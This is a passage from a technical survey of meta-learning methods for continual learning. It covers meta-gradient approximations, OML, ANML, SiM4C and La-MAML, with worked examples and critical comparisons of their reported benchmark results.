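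Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, found a larger difference. They used five inner steps on five-class tasks from two few-shot benchmarks, miniImageNet and tieredImageNet. With one example per class, exact MAML reached 46.5% accuracy on miniImageNet and 47.0% on tieredImageNet, while the first-order version reached 44.6% and 43.5%. With five examples per class, the gaps were 1.3 and 1.8 points. But they stopped training early, at 20,000 iterations, to bring out the effect of errors in the meta-gradient. Such errors slow convergence, so longer training might close some of the gap.

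Neither result is strong evidence about forgetting. In few-shot learning, the inner and outer examples come from the same task, so the counterparts of H_old g_new and H_new g_old are equal on average, and dropping one only halves the weight on alignment. In a stream of tasks, the two terms can differ greatly, as in the one-weight example. A better test is to run the same continual-learning method both ways, as Gupta and colleagues did with La-MAML.

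### Truncating the backward pass

Truncation runs all k inner steps but differentiates through only the last few. It treats the weights just before those last steps as the starting weights, which removes the earlier factors from the product. The time and memory for the backward pass then depend on the number of steps differentiated instead of on k.

Chen and colleagues varied how many of the four inner steps the backward pass covered, using documents of about 1,000 tokens and questions that depend on a single fact hidden in the text. Accuracy was 100% when the backward pass covered at least two steps, 98.8% when it covered only the last, and 92.4% when it covered none, which is the first-order approximation. Most of the benefit of differentiating through the inner loop therefore came from a single step. Ordinary fine-tuning with the document in view scored 91.1% on the same kind of question.

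The test was easy, though, and three perfect scores can hide real differences. The drop to 92.4% may also be due to untrained learning rates. PERK learns a separate learning rate for each layer and inner step, and these rates affect the meta-loss only through the inner steps. If full truncation also cut that path, the outer loop could not train them.

Truncation should do the least harm when the later inner steps erase most of the starting weights' influence anyway. In the table, it gets the sharp direction nearly right because two factors of 0.2 leave little of the gradient. It does worse in the flat direction, where all five factors matter about equally. When curvature is negative, the factors exceed 1. For the worst case of this kind, with αH equal to −0.25 in every direction and five inner steps, the error bounds from Zhang and colleagues imply that keeping one factor removes only 12%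 of the first-order error, and keeping four removes 70%.

### Implicit gradients

The implicit method avoids differentiating through the steps at all. It adds a penalty (ρ/2)‖φ − θ‖² to the inner loss, which pulls the adapted weights φ toward the starting weights θ, and assumes that the inner loop reaches the minimum φ* of the total. At that point

∇L(φ*) + ρ(φ* − θ) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to θ shows that a small change in the starting weights moves φ* by (I + H/ρ)⁻¹ times that change. The meta-gradient is therefore

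(I + H/ρ)⁻¹ g

where H is the Hessian of L at φ* and g is the gradient of the meta-loss there. With ρ = 2, the multipliers in the two-weight example are 0.2 and 0.8. They again shrink the sharp direction more, though they belong to a different inner problem from the five-step one.

The formula doesn't depend on the path taken by the inner loop, so memory does not grow with the number of steps. But the method still requires solving a linear system, usually with an iterative solver that needs a Hessian-vector product at each iteration. Solving the system inexactly adds error, as does stopping the inner loop short of the minimum. In the few-shot tests by Zhang and colleagues, the implicit method scored 1.1 to 4.3 points below exact MAML, and with five examples per class it was worse than the first-order version in every setting. The method also seems poorly suited to continual learning with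 inner loops of only a few trial steps, which may not end near a minimum.

### The binomial expansion

Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying out the product of factors and keeping only the terms with few Hessians. If the Hessian stayed the same, five steps would give

(I − αH)⁵ = I − 5αH + 10α²H² − 10α³H³ + 5α⁴H⁴ − α⁵H⁵

When αH is small, the first few terms are enough because the later ones are tiny. Keeping only the first few still uses some information from every inner step, unlike truncation. With products of up to two Hessians, the method scored 46.2% on miniImageNet with one example per class, close to exact MAML's 46.5%, while truncation to two steps scored 44.9%. Averaged over both benchmarks and all window lengths, it beat truncation by 1.33 points with one example per class and 0.27 with five.

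The expansion is inaccurate when αH is not small. In the sharp direction of the table, αH is 0.8, and stopping after the H² term gives 1 − 4 + 6.4 = 3.4, but the correct value is almost zero. The first-order approximation, which gives 1, is closer. Zhang and colleagues state that the error falls rapidly only if the learning rate is small enough, and this requirement gets stricter as the number of inner steps grows.

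The method doesn't reduce the arithmetic either. For five inner steps and products of up to two Hessians, it computes eight Hessian-vector products in two rounds of four, while the exact method needs five. It gains speed because the four products in a round can run at the same time, whereas the exact method must compute its five in sequence. This helps with small networks that leave much of a GPU idle. With a large language model, a single product can keep a GPU busy, so the binomial method might well be slower than the exact one.

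### Mixed-mode differentiation

MixFlow-MG, a method from Kemaev and colleagues, computes the exact meta-gradient with a different combination of automatic differentiation modes. The backward pass through the inner loop multiplies each Hessian by a vector from the left, which standard software does by applying reverse mode twice. Because the Hessian is symmetric, multiplying from the right gives the same result, so the program can use forward mode over reverse mode instead. This avoids storing the activations from the inner backward pass and requires changing only a few lines of code.

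Kemaev and colleagues tested the method on language models of 57 to 306 million parameters with two, four or eight inner steps. The outer loop learned starting weights, a learning rate for every parameter, or a weight for each training example. Activation memory fell by about 75% or more in 80% of the configurations, and by over 90% in the best cases. Running time fell less, by a median of 12% and a maximum of 25%. The memory saving grows with the number of layers, because the standard program stores values for every block of the network while forward mode can reuse a single buffer.

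If the outer loop learns only a few numbers, such as one learning rate for the whole network, a program can use forward mode for the entire inner loop and store no activations. But the computation grows in proportion to the number of quantities learned, which rules this out for per-parameter learning rates.

MixFlow-MG still needs memory for the copy of the weights and optimiser state that checkpointing stores for each inner step. For a billion weights and Adam, an optimiser that keeps two extra numbers per weight, each copy takes 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Eight inner steps would need 96 gigabytes before counting activations.

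### Updating fewer weights

The stored copies take less memory if the inner loop updates only part of the network. Tandon and colleagues update one type of layer in the last quarter of the network's blocks, or 88 million weights in their 760-million-parameter model. At four bytes per weight, copies for 128 inner steps would take about 45 gigabytes, compared with 389 gigabytes for the whole model. The backward pass also takes less compute because it can stop before the earlier blocks.

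Updating too few weights hurts performance. In the same model, which has 24 layers, updating six worked about as well as updating twelve, but with three or fewer the model could no longer make full use of longer texts. Chen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they made PERK's adapter smaller. Cutting its rank, which determines how many weights it has, from 256 to 16 lowered accuracy from 100% to 99.0% on questions that needed one fact, but from 89.1% to 84.7% on questions that needed three.

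## Training in advance on simulated task streams: OML, ANML and SiM4C

The extra computation for meta-gradients matters less if a developer does it only once, before deployment. In advance meta-training, both loops run on a large collection of practice tasks, and the finished network then learns its real stream with ordinary gradient steps. The drawback is that someone has to supply the practice tasks. MER instead meta-learns during the stream, where both loops run on the one stream that the network has to learn, and the outer loop can test for forgetting only on what is in the buffer.

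### Forgetting as the training signal

Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, split a network into two parts. The representation layers, with weights θ, turn an input into a list of features, and the prediction layers, with weights W, turn the features into an answer. Their method, online-aware meta-learning (OML), rehearses deployment. The inner loop goes through a stream in order, one class after another, and takes a step on W for each example:

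Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ − α∇_W ℓⱼ(θ, Wⱼ₋₁)

Here ℓⱼ is the loss on the jth example. After k steps, the outer loop computes the meta-loss at (θ, Wₖ) on examples from the whole problem, including classes from early in the stream. If the later steps have made predictions on those early classes worse, the meta-loss goes up. The outer loop adjusts both θ and the starting values of W to reduce the meta-loss.

On Omniglot, Javed and White used streams of 200 characters with five images each, so an exact meta-gradient would require backpropagating through 1,000 steps. They truncated it instead by computing the meta-loss on the classes seen so far every five steps, storing its gradient and cutting the computation graph. The loss still includes errors on early classes, but each gradient reflects only how the last five steps contributed to them. Later work simplified this further by having the inner loop learn a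 single class and computing the meta-loss on that class plus a random sample of images from all the practice classes. This sample, called the remember set, stands in for everything the network has already learned.

To check whether the ordering of the inner loop matters, Javed and White trained a second representation with the same number of inner steps, but took each step on a whole batch. The two representations did equally well when the new classes arrived shuffled, but OML's did better when they arrived one after another.

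On 50 new characters, learned one at a time with no buffer, the network reached 64.7% accuracy with OML's representation and 21.2% with one trained conventionally on the same practice classes. Shuffling the new examples raised these to 75.1% and 54.3%. So OML reduced the loss from sequential training from 33 points to 10, but its features also made the new characters easier to learn in any order. OML also improved results with replay. MER with a buffer of 200 reached 76.0% on OML's representation and 62.8% on the conventional one.

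### Why the features become sparse

OML learned a sparse representation, although its objective has no sparsity term. On average, 3.8% of the features were active for a given image, compared with 38% after conventional pretraining, and every feature was active for some images. When Javed and White used a penalty to force a similar level of sparsity, 14% of the features were never active.

The dot product explains why sparsity helps. Suppose the prediction part is a single linear layer. Let z be the features of an example and e the error in the output, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The gradient for this layer is the product of e and z, so for two examples

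gᵢ · gⱼ = (eᵢ · eⱼ)(zᵢ · zⱼ)

For a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability, eᵢ · eⱼ is 0.9 if the examples belong to the same class and −0.1 if they don't. Overlapping features therefore produce transfer within a class and interference between classes. OML's representation has 2,304 features, and about 88 are active for each image. If the active features were chosen at random, two images would share about three of them. If 38% of the features were active instead, two images would share more than 300.

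Overlap within a class is useful, so the sparsest representation isn't necessarily the best. This is consistent with the results for ANML and SiM4C, which activate more features than OML and forget less.

### A network that gates another network

*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) kept OML's objective and changed the architecture. Its method, ANML (a neuromodulated meta-learning algorithm), runs an ordinary prediction network and a gating network on the same image. The gating network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each of the prediction network's features, and ANML multiplies the features by these numbers before the final layer.

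A gate near zero stops a feature from affecting the output and shrinks the gradient that flows back through it. The smaller gradient protects stored knowledge during learning. Beaulieu and colleagues argue that this protection alone would not be enough, because two skills stored in separate parts of a network can still interfere if both parts influence the output at once.

During advance training, the inner loop takes 20 steps on the 20 images of one character. The meta-loss then covers those 20 images and a remember set of 64. Before each inner loop, the program resets the final-layer weights for that character, so that the network has to learn it afresh. The methods differ in which weights each stage changes:

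| Method | Inner loop | Outer loop | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OML | Prediction layers | All layers | Prediction layers |
| ANML | Whole prediction network | Prediction and gating networks | Final layer of the prediction network |
| SiM4C | Final layer | All layers | Final layer |

The main test has 600 new characters with 15 training images each. The network trains on every image once, one character after another, and must choose among all 600 when tested. After these 9,000 updates, ANML classified 63.8% of held-out images correctly. With the training images shuffled, it reached 71%, so the sequential order lowered accuracy by only about seven points. A network trained from scratch needed 20 shuffled passes over the data to reach 61.8%.

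Gating cut the share of active features from 52.8% to 5.9% and separated the classes better. A classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours in feature space scored 57% on the features before gating and 81.1% after.

It is less clear that gating explains ANML's lead over OML. Beaulieu and colleagues measured 18.2% for OML, and 44.2% when only its last layer kept learning after deployment, so changing which layers learned added 26 points by itself. According to the notes to Javed and White's program, which GitPedia's *Mrcl* (2019) reproduces, they fixed a bug on 5 July 2020 that had produced incorrect meta-gradients, and the corrected version, with a single linear prediction layer, can match ANML without any gating. Beaulieu and colleagues had published their comparison five months before the fix.

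### SiM4C: one inner step

Both methods try to make the inner loop resemble deployment, where the network takes thousands of steps. Cetin, Carta and Celiktutan (2023), in *A Simple Recipe to Meta-Learn Forward and Backward Transfer*, go the other way. Their method, SiM4C, takes one inner step on one image:

W′ = W − α∇_W ℓ(θ, W)

It then computes the meta-loss at (θ, W′) on all 20 images of that character and a remember set of 64, and updates all the weights with the exact meta-gradient. It does not use a gating network.

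Cetin and colleagues argue that taking only one inner-loop step makes the problem harder in one respect, although a single step can cause little forgetting. ANML's inner loop trains the network on every image of the new character that appears in the meta-loss, so memorising them is enough. SiM4C's trains it on one image, and the network then has to recognise the other 19. Cetin and colleagues expect this to push the network to reuse what it has learned from other characters. The unseen images also add variety to the meta-loss and reduce its noise. A single step keeps the exact gradient stable and limits the compute it needs.

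Training on one step can also prepare a network for 9,000 steps because, to first order, the damage from a sequence is the sum of the damage from each step. If the gradient on any new image rarely conflicts with those on old images, a long run of small steps should do limited harm. This reasoning gets weaker as the weights drift away from where the outer loop aligned the gradients, but freezing the representation after deployment limits the drift.

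On the same test of 600 characters, SiM4C scored above 71%, compared with 62% for ANML and 56% for the best available version of OML. Its advance training ran about four times as fast as ANML's and five times as fast as OML's, and used the least GPU memory. Cetin and colleagues reported whichever saved version of each older method did best on the test characters, which favored those methods. ANML needed this help because it was learning not to forget the particular characters it practiced on. After 20,000 steps of advance training, its accuracy on new characters began to fall, while its accuracy on the practice characters kept rising and eventually passed SiM4C's.

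Cetin and colleagues also varied SiM4C one part at a time:

| Version of SiM4C | Accuracy on held-out images (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard, one inner step | 71.3 |
| Two inner steps | 71.4 |
| Five inner steps | 70.9 |
| Ten inner steps | 70.2 |
| Twenty inner steps | 68.0 |
| First-order meta-gradient | 69.2 |
| No unseen images of the current character | 70.9 |
| No remember set | 0.4 |

The remember set is essential because without it the meta-loss would not penalise forgetting. The case for a short inner loop is reasonable but modest. Going from one step to 20 lowered test accuracy by 3.3 points and made each update take 3.4 times as long. Accuracy on the training images stayed at about 97% throughout, so the longer loop hurt generalisation rather than memory, as Cetin and colleagues had predicted.

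Their emphasis on unseen images has weaker support, since removing the 19 extra images lowered the score by only 0.4 points on this benchmark. Cetin and colleagues suggest that the remember set already contains unseen images, including some of the current character. But its 64 images are drawn from 963 characters, so they include the current one in only about one of every 15 updates. The remember set may still teach the network to generalise across characters.

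These ablations also leave much of the nine-point lead over ANML unexplained. Even with 20 inner steps, SiM4C was about six points ahead. None of the published runs combines 20 steps with first-order gradients, a setup that would be the closest match to the older methods. Small differences in architecture, such as the type of normalisation, might account for some of the gap.

### Whether the older code used exact gradients

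Cetin and colleagues state that the public code for OML and ANML computes first-order meta-gradients, but the papers give a different impression. Javed and White describe differentiating through 400 steps on a simpler problem, and Beaulieu and colleagues describe passing the gradient back through all 20 inner steps.

The history of the code supports Cetin and colleagues. According to the notes reproduced by GitPedia, Javed and White adapted their program from a public version of MAML written in PyTorch, a neural-network library. That version computes each inner gradient without the setting `create_graph=True`, which a program needs to differentiate through a gradient, as a reply in the forum thread *Autograd doesn't retain the computation graph on a meta-learning algorithm* explains. Without it, PyTorch treats the inner gradient as a constant, which gives the first-order approximation. ANML's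 code seems to have the same origin, since the training script in UVM Neurobotics Lab's *ANML* is called `mrcl_classification.py`, after the name of OML's repository. The statement is therefore probably right about the original programs, but it is less certain for OML after July 2020, because the bug fix changed how the program computed meta-gradients.

The difference matters in a particular way for OML, whose inner loop never changes the representation. For one inner step, the exact meta-gradient for θ is

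∂L/∂θ − α(∂²ℓ/∂θ∂W)(∂L/∂W)

where L is the meta-loss and its derivatives are taken at W′. The second term measures how different features would have changed the inner step itself, and the first-order version drops it. The outer loop can still find features with which old answers survive a given step, but it gets no signal about how to make the step less harmful.

In practice, first-order gradients seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. SiM4C's accuracy fell by 2.1 points with them, and the exact version took almost no extra time, probably because the inner step updates only the final layer. UVM Neurobotics Lab later rewrote ANML with `higher`, a library for differentiating through inner loops, and reached 65% on 600 characters, compared with the original 63.8%. If the new version computes exact gradients, they improved accuracy little, though the training settings may have differed too. First-order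 gradients have also remained in use for larger networks. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) adds replay to OML and ANML for language tasks and uses them in the outer loop.

### Where the practice tasks come from

The main objection to all three methods is that advance training requires many tasks similar to the ones the network will face later. On Omniglot, the network is first trained on 963 handwritten characters, all available at once, and then learns new characters from the same collection. Many real streams come with no comparable set of training tasks. *Meta Continual Learning via Dynamic Programming* (2020) has OML and ANML learn their representations from the stream itself in its experiments, because data for advance training may not be available.

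SiM4C needs less practice data than ANML. With as few as 100 practice characters, or five images of each, it reached around 60%, while ANML fell as low as 21%. This only partly resolves the objection, because the test characters still came from the same collection. Beaulieu and colleagues left open whether ANML would work on a different kind of task, and its overfitting to the practice characters is a reason to doubt that it would.

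Another response is to do without advance training. Javed and White suggested periodically improving the representation on a buffer of recent data, and Gupta and colleagues later built La-MAML around a version of the OML objective that runs during the stream. Cetin and colleagues turned SiM4C into an extra loss for replay methods. At each update, the program takes a trial step on the current batch, θ′ = θ − η∇L_new(θ), and then descends the gradient of

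L_new(θ) + L_old(θ) + L_future(θ′) + L_old(θ′)

The old examples come from the buffer and are weighted as the replay method specifies. The "future" examples should be unseen data from the current task, but storing an extra batch would give SiM4C an unfair memory advantage. Cetin and colleagues therefore cropped and flipped the current images a second time or, for digits, split the batch in two.

They added this loss to plain replay and to two versions of dark experience replay (DER), Buzzega and colleagues' method, which also stores the network's earlier outputs. Accuracy rose in 35 of 36 comparisons with buffers of 200 and 500 examples, but the gains varied widely. On CIFAR-10 without task labels, plain replay with 200 examples rose from 44.8% to 54.8%, while the DER methods gained only one to two points. On TinyImageNet without task labels, the gains were between 0.4 and 2.4 points, and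 on digits the changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.1 points. The tests on photographs allowed 50 or 100 passes over each task, so they provide little evidence about the single-pass setting.

Some of the gain comes simply from doing more training. Cetin and colleagues ran a control that replaces the meta-gradient with an additional ordinary step on newly cropped and flipped images. On CIFAR-10 without task labels, the accuracies were:

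| Replay method and buffer size | Alone (%) | With an extra ordinary step (%) | With SiM4C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay, 200 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| Plain replay, 500 | 57.7 | 61.0 | 66.1 |
| DER, 200 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
| DER, 500 | 70.5 | 65.1 | 72.6 |

For plain replay with the smaller buffer, nine of the ten points gained come from the extra step. In the other three rows, the meta-gradient adds 2.3 to 7.6 points over the control, and with DER the extra step alone made results worse. Meta-learning during the stream therefore seems to help here, and the extra time it takes is moderate. Adding SiM4C to DER increased the time per update by less than switching to the stronger version of DER did.

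## La-MAML: a learned learning rate for every parameter

Look-ahead MAML (La-MAML), from Gupta and colleagues, runs both loops during the stream, so it needs no practice tasks. Its outer loop learns the weights and a separate learning rate for each one. La-MAML builds on continual MAML (C-MAML), which aligns gradients but keeps its learning rates fixed. Comparing the two helps show how much of La-MAML's accuracy comes from alignment and how much from the learned rates.

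### C-MAML: aligning the new task with the old ones

For each batch of new data, C-MAML does the following:

1. It splits the batch into k parts and takes k inner steps on a copy of the weights, one for each part. These steps use new data only.
2. It draws a random batch from the buffer and computes the meta-loss at the end of the inner steps, on the old and new examples together.
3. It updates the original weights with the meta-gradient and throws the copy away.
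4. It offers the new examples to the buffer by reservoir sampling.

In the experiments, each batch has ten new examples, and the meta-loss also includes ten stored ones. The inner loop takes ten steps on digits and five on photographs. In the single-pass setting, C-MAML can repeat the first three steps up to ten times before it discards the batch.

With one inner step, C-MAML approximately minimises

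Σᵢ [Lᵢ − α(gᵢ · g_new)]

where the sum runs over all tasks so far, including the new one. MER rewards alignment between every pair of examples, so it also keeps realigning old tasks with each other. C-MAML rewards only alignment with the new task. Gupta and colleagues argue that this is much more efficient. MER draws its batches evenly from everything seen so far, so after t tasks the new one has only about a 1/t share of the updates, and MER has to make many passes to learn it.

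Old tasks could drift out of alignment with each other. Gupta and colleagues checked for this on CIFAR-100 by measuring the average alignment among old tasks as the stream grew from 2 tasks to 11. It stayed positive and roughly constant.

### What the first-order version loses

The first-order version of C-MAML drops the alignment term H_new g_old and keeps only H_old g_new. The remaining term is the gradient of g_old · g_new with g_new held fixed at its current value. The update therefore moves the weights to where g_old aligns better with the current g_new, but it does not account for how the move changes g_new.

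In few-shot learning, dropping one term only halves the weight on alignment. However, Nichol and colleagues' argument for this requires the inner and outer batches to come from the same distribution, and in C-MAML they do not. Gupta and colleagues' proof that C-MAML minimises the sum above uses both terms, so it covers only the exact version.

### The gradient of a learning rate

La-MAML gives each weight its own learning rate. Let n be the gradient of the new loss at the starting weights. A single inner step moves weight i to

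θ′ᵢ = θᵢ − αᵢnᵢ

Let m be the gradient of the meta-loss at θ′. Raising αᵢ by a small amount shifts θ′ᵢ by −nᵢ times that amount and leaves every other weight alone. By the chain rule, the gradient of the meta-loss with respect to αᵢ is −mᵢnᵢ, or for all the rates at once

−m ⊙ n

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For one inner step this is exact. It needs no second derivatives, because neither the starting weights nor n depends on the learning rates.

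With k inner steps, the formula becomes

−m ⊙ (n₀ + n₁ + ··· + nₖ₋₁)

where m is now the gradient at the final weights. This is a first-order approximation. A higher rate in the first step changes where the network computes the second gradient, and the formula ignores that effect. With two steps, the missing term is n₀ ⊙ H₁(α ⊙ m), which does contain a Hessian.

La-MAML raises the learning rate of weight i when mᵢ and nᵢ have the same sign, because moving the weight further during the inner loop would have lowered the meta-loss, and reduces the rate when they have opposite signs. Because the meta-loss includes new data, a rate falls only if the harm to the old tasks outweighs the benefit to the new task. Hypergradient descent, a method for ordinary training, uses nearly the same product but takes both gradients from successive training steps.

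La-MAML updates the rates first and then uses the new rates for the lasting update to the weights:

α ← α − η × (gradient for the rates)

θ ← θ − max(0, α) ⊙ (meta-gradient)

Here η is the step size for the rates. The lasting update is therefore smaller for weights whose trial steps have just done damage, hence the "look-ahead" in the name. Meta-SGD, an earlier few-shot method, also learns a rate for each weight but uses these rates only for the inner steps. Clipping at zero matters because a negative rate would move a weight uphill on the meta-loss.

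Clipping can also block learning that the new task needs. In a blog post about the method, Gupta and colleagues call clipping only half of the solution and argue that aligning the gradients first leaves less to clip. The learned rates also take memory, since La-MAML stores one extra number for every weight.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and these losses:

old loss = ½[(a − 1)² + (b − 2)²]

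new loss = ½[(a − 1)² + (b + 2)²]

Both are lowest at a = 1, but the old task needs b = 2 and the new one b = −2. The weights start at (0, 0), where both losses are 2.5. Both learning rates start at 0.1, η is 0.05, and the meta-loss is the sum of the two losses. One iteration of first-order La-MAML goes as follows:

1. The new gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, 2), so the inner step leads to (0.1, −0.2).
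2. At that point the old gradient is (−0.9, −2.2) and the new one is (−0.9, 1.8). They add up to a meta-gradient of (−1.8, −0.4).
3. The gradient for the rates is −(−1.8, −0.4) ⊙ (−1, 2) = (−1.8, 0.8). The rate for a rises to 0.19 and the rate for b falls to 0.06.
4. Starting again from (0, 0), the lasting update moves the weights to (0.19 × 1.8, 0.06 × 0.4) = (0.342, 0.024).

The old loss falls to about 2.17 and the new one to about 2.26. A plain step on the new task would have raised the old loss to 2.825. The table compares several methods from the same starting point, all with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Replay here sums the two gradients, to match the meta-loss.

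| Update | Weights afterwards | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step on the new task | (0.1, −0.2) | 2.825 | 2.025 |
| A-GEM | (0.16, −0.08) | 2.516 | 2.196 |
| Replay | (0.2, 0) | 2.320 | 2.320 |
| C-MAML, first-order | (0.18, 0.04) | 2.257 | 2.417 |
| La-MAML, first-order | (0.342, 0.024) | 2.169 | 2.265 |

Replay also lowers both losses, so the old task is protected even without learned rates. Here, learned rates mostly speed up learning on a, the weight on which the tasks agree. Replay with a rate of 0.19 would bring both losses down to about 2.19. But someone would have to know in advance that a higher rate was safe, and in a real network it would be safe for some weights and not for others. After a second iteration of La-MAML, the two rates are about 0.225 and 0.040.

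The example also shows that C-MAML with fixed rates is biased toward the old task. The sum of the losses is lowest at b = 0, where each loss is 2, but C-MAML settles at b = 0.22, because a trial step on the new task from there lands on 0. At b = 0.22, the old loss is 1.58 and the new loss is 2.47. Gupta and colleagues accept this bias because the exact minimum would be out of date as soon as another task arrived.

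### Weights that stop learning

Gupta and colleagues describe low rates as temporary. Methods such as EWC add penalties until the network has little freedom left to learn, whereas a learned rate can rise again when the gradients align. In the example, η = 0.15 would have lowered the rate for b to −0.02. The lasting update would use zero instead, but the inner loop would still use the negative value, and later gradients could raise the rate again.

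According to *Learning where to learn* (von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the released program works differently because it also clips the rates in the inner loop. Once a rate falls below zero, small changes to it have no effect on the inner steps, so its gradient is zero and it stays there. By the end of training, La-MAML had frozen 20% of the weights on MNIST Rotations, 25% on Permutations and 47% on Many Permutations, including at least 96% of the final layer on all three.

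So in practice La-MAML can use up a network's capacity to learn, much as EWC can. After the 100 tasks of Many Permutations, almost half the weights could no longer change, and a longer sequence of tasks would presumably freeze more.

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether the exact rates matter by replacing them with on/off switches. Each weight either learned at a common rate or did not learn at all, and frozen weights could start learning again. Averaged over five seeds, retained accuracy with the switches was 77.8% on Rotations, 76.9% on Permutations and 50.8% on Many Permutations, compared with 77.4%, 74.3% and 48.5% for La-MAML. On these benchmarks, choosing which weights to update seems to matter more than how far to move them. However, C-MAML, which learns no rates, does almost as well as La-MAML on digits, so digits are a weak test of what the rates contribute.

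### Results on digits, and the speed advantage over MER

Gupta and colleagues ran the digit benchmarks in the single-pass setting, with five seeds and the same small network as in the MER experiments. The buffer held 200 examples, or 500 for Many Permutations. Besides C-MAML and La-MAML, they tested Sync, a variant that uses learned rates in the inner loop but a fixed rate for the lasting update, as in Meta-SGD. The table shows retained accuracy in per cent, with BTI in brackets.

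| Method | Rotations | Permutations | Many Permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MER | 77.4 (−5.6) | 73.5 (−10.0) | 47.4 (−17.8) |
| C-MAML | 77.3 (−7.9) | 74.5 (−10.4) | 47.3 (−20.9) |
| Sync | 74.1 (−6.7) | 70.5 (−14.0) | 44.5 (−24.2) |
| La-MAML | 77.4 (−8.6) | 74.3 (−7.6) | 48.5 (−13.0) |

La-MAML is about as accurate as MER. The learned rates raise C-MAML's accuracy by at most 1.2 points, but they reduce forgetting on the two permutation benchmarks. On Many Permutations, La-MAML's BTI is eight points better than C-MAML's but its final accuracy is only slightly higher, so it must have learned each task less well at first.

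La-MAML's clearer gain is in speed. One pass over MNIST Rotations took La-MAML about 46 seconds and MER about 218, and the times on Permutations were similar. Most of the difference probably comes from MER computing more gradients. On Rotations, MER takes 55 single-example steps for every new example. La-MAML goes over each batch of ten examples five times, with ten inner steps each time, and on the digit benchmarks it also evaluates the meta-loss after every inner step. It therefore computes roughly 100 gradients per batch, or ten per new example.

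For the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020, Joel Joseph and Alex Gu reran many of the experiments with the original code, in a report also titled *La-MAML*. On their hardware, La-MAML took about 6 minutes on Rotations and MER took about 30, a similar ratio.

A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that MER is a slow method to compare against, and asked for timings against a faster one such as replay (comments published as *Look-ahead Meta Learning for Continual Learning*, 2020). Joseph and Gu report that a single pass over CIFAR-100 took about 10 minutes with replay and about 2 hours with La-MAML, although both made ten updates on each batch. Ten passes took 30 minutes with replay and 3 hours with La-MAML. La-MAML is fast for a meta-learning method, but it still took 6 to 12 times as long as replay.

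### Results on photographs

The photographic benchmarks, Split CIFAR-100 and Split TinyImageNet, show larger differences. Gupta and colleagues ran three seeds with buffers of 200 and 400 examples, about two per class. They tuned the learning rates for every method and, in the single-pass setting, also the number of updates per batch.

Another variant, La-ER, learns the rates as La-MAML does but updates the weights as plain replay does. La-ER thus has learned rates without the meta-gradient that encourages alignment, while C-MAML has that meta-gradient but no learned rates. The table gives retained accuracy as a percentage.

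| Method | CIFAR-100, single pass | CIFAR-100, up to ten passes | TinyImageNet, single pass | TinyImageNet, up to ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 47.9 | 59.7 | 39.4 | 48.2 |
| MER | 51.4 | not run | 44.9 | not run |
| C-MAML (alignment only) | 55.6 | 65.4 | 48.8 | 61.9 |
| La-ER (learned rates only) | 56.1 | 67.2 | 44.8 | 54.8 |
| Sync | 59.0 | 67.1 | 52.8 | 65.4 |
| La-MAML | 61.2 | 70.1 | 52.6 | 67.0 |

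In the single-pass setting on CIFAR-100, La-MAML had a retained accuracy of 61.18%, compared with 47.88% for replay. La-MAML led replay by 10 to 19 percentage points in all four comparisons. Even with up to ten passes, its accuracy was well below that of training on all the tasks shuffled together, which reached 85.6% on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on TinyImageNet.

La-MAML also forgot less than replay in every comparison. Its BTI was −9.0 against −12.5 in a single pass over CIFAR-100, and −3.7 against −14.3 in a single pass over TinyImageNet. iCaRL, a replay method that also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, had a better BTI than La-MAML in three of the four comparisons, by about one point in each single-pass test and by five points on TinyImageNet with up to ten passes. But iCaRL's final accuracy was 7 to 12 points lower than La-MAML's.

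### Alignment and learned rates each help

Replay uses neither alignment nor learned rates, C-MAML adds alignment, La-ER adds learned rates, and La-MAML adds both. On a single pass over CIFAR-100, alignment alone improves on replay by 7.7 points, learned rates alone by 8.2, and both together by 13.3. On TinyImageNet with up to ten passes, the corresponding gains are 13.7, 6.5 and 18.8 points. In all four comparisons, the combined gain is one to three points less than the sum of the separate gains, so their effects overlap only a little. Alignment contributes more than learned rates on TinyImageNet and slightly less on CIFAR-100.

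The evidence for using the learned rates in the lasting update is weaker. La-MAML beats Sync by 2.2 and 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.6 on TinyImageNet with up to ten passes, but trails it by 0.3 points in a single pass over TinyImageNet. In the single-pass runs, standard deviations across seeds range from 1.3 to 2.6 points. On digits, La-MAML leads Sync by three to four points, but Sync also does worse than C-MAML there. Learning the rates for the inner loop alone therefore seems to hurt on digits and help on photographs, and it is not clear why.

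Gupta and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of new and replayed examples, which is the dot product after scaling both gradients to length 1. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.002 for replay, 0.018 for C-MAML, 0.023 for Sync and 0.019 for La-MAML. The meta-learning methods increased alignment about eightfold or more, but all four values are close to zero, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular.

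La-MAML scored 5.6 points higher than C-MAML in the single pass over CIFAR-100 with almost the same cosine similarity. This is less puzzling than it looks. When every weight has its own rate, a step on new data changes the old loss by approximately

−Σᵢ αᵢ g_old,ᵢ g_new,ᵢ

so La-MAML can reduce interference by lowering αᵢ where the product is negative, without changing either gradient. The cosine similarity leaves out the rates and cannot detect this.

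As a more direct check, Gupta and colleagues measured La-MAML's accuracy before and after the inner steps over the first five CIFAR-100 tasks. Early on, a few steps on new data sharply reduced accuracy on the tasks seen so far. Later, similar steps reduced it only slightly, so the weights had become more resistant to forgetting.

### Do second derivatives matter here?

Gupta and colleagues report that the first- and second-order versions of their methods differed by only 1 to 2% in retained accuracy. They say the difference is small because deep networks have near-zero Hessians, which they attribute to the ReLU activation function. ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear almost everywhere.

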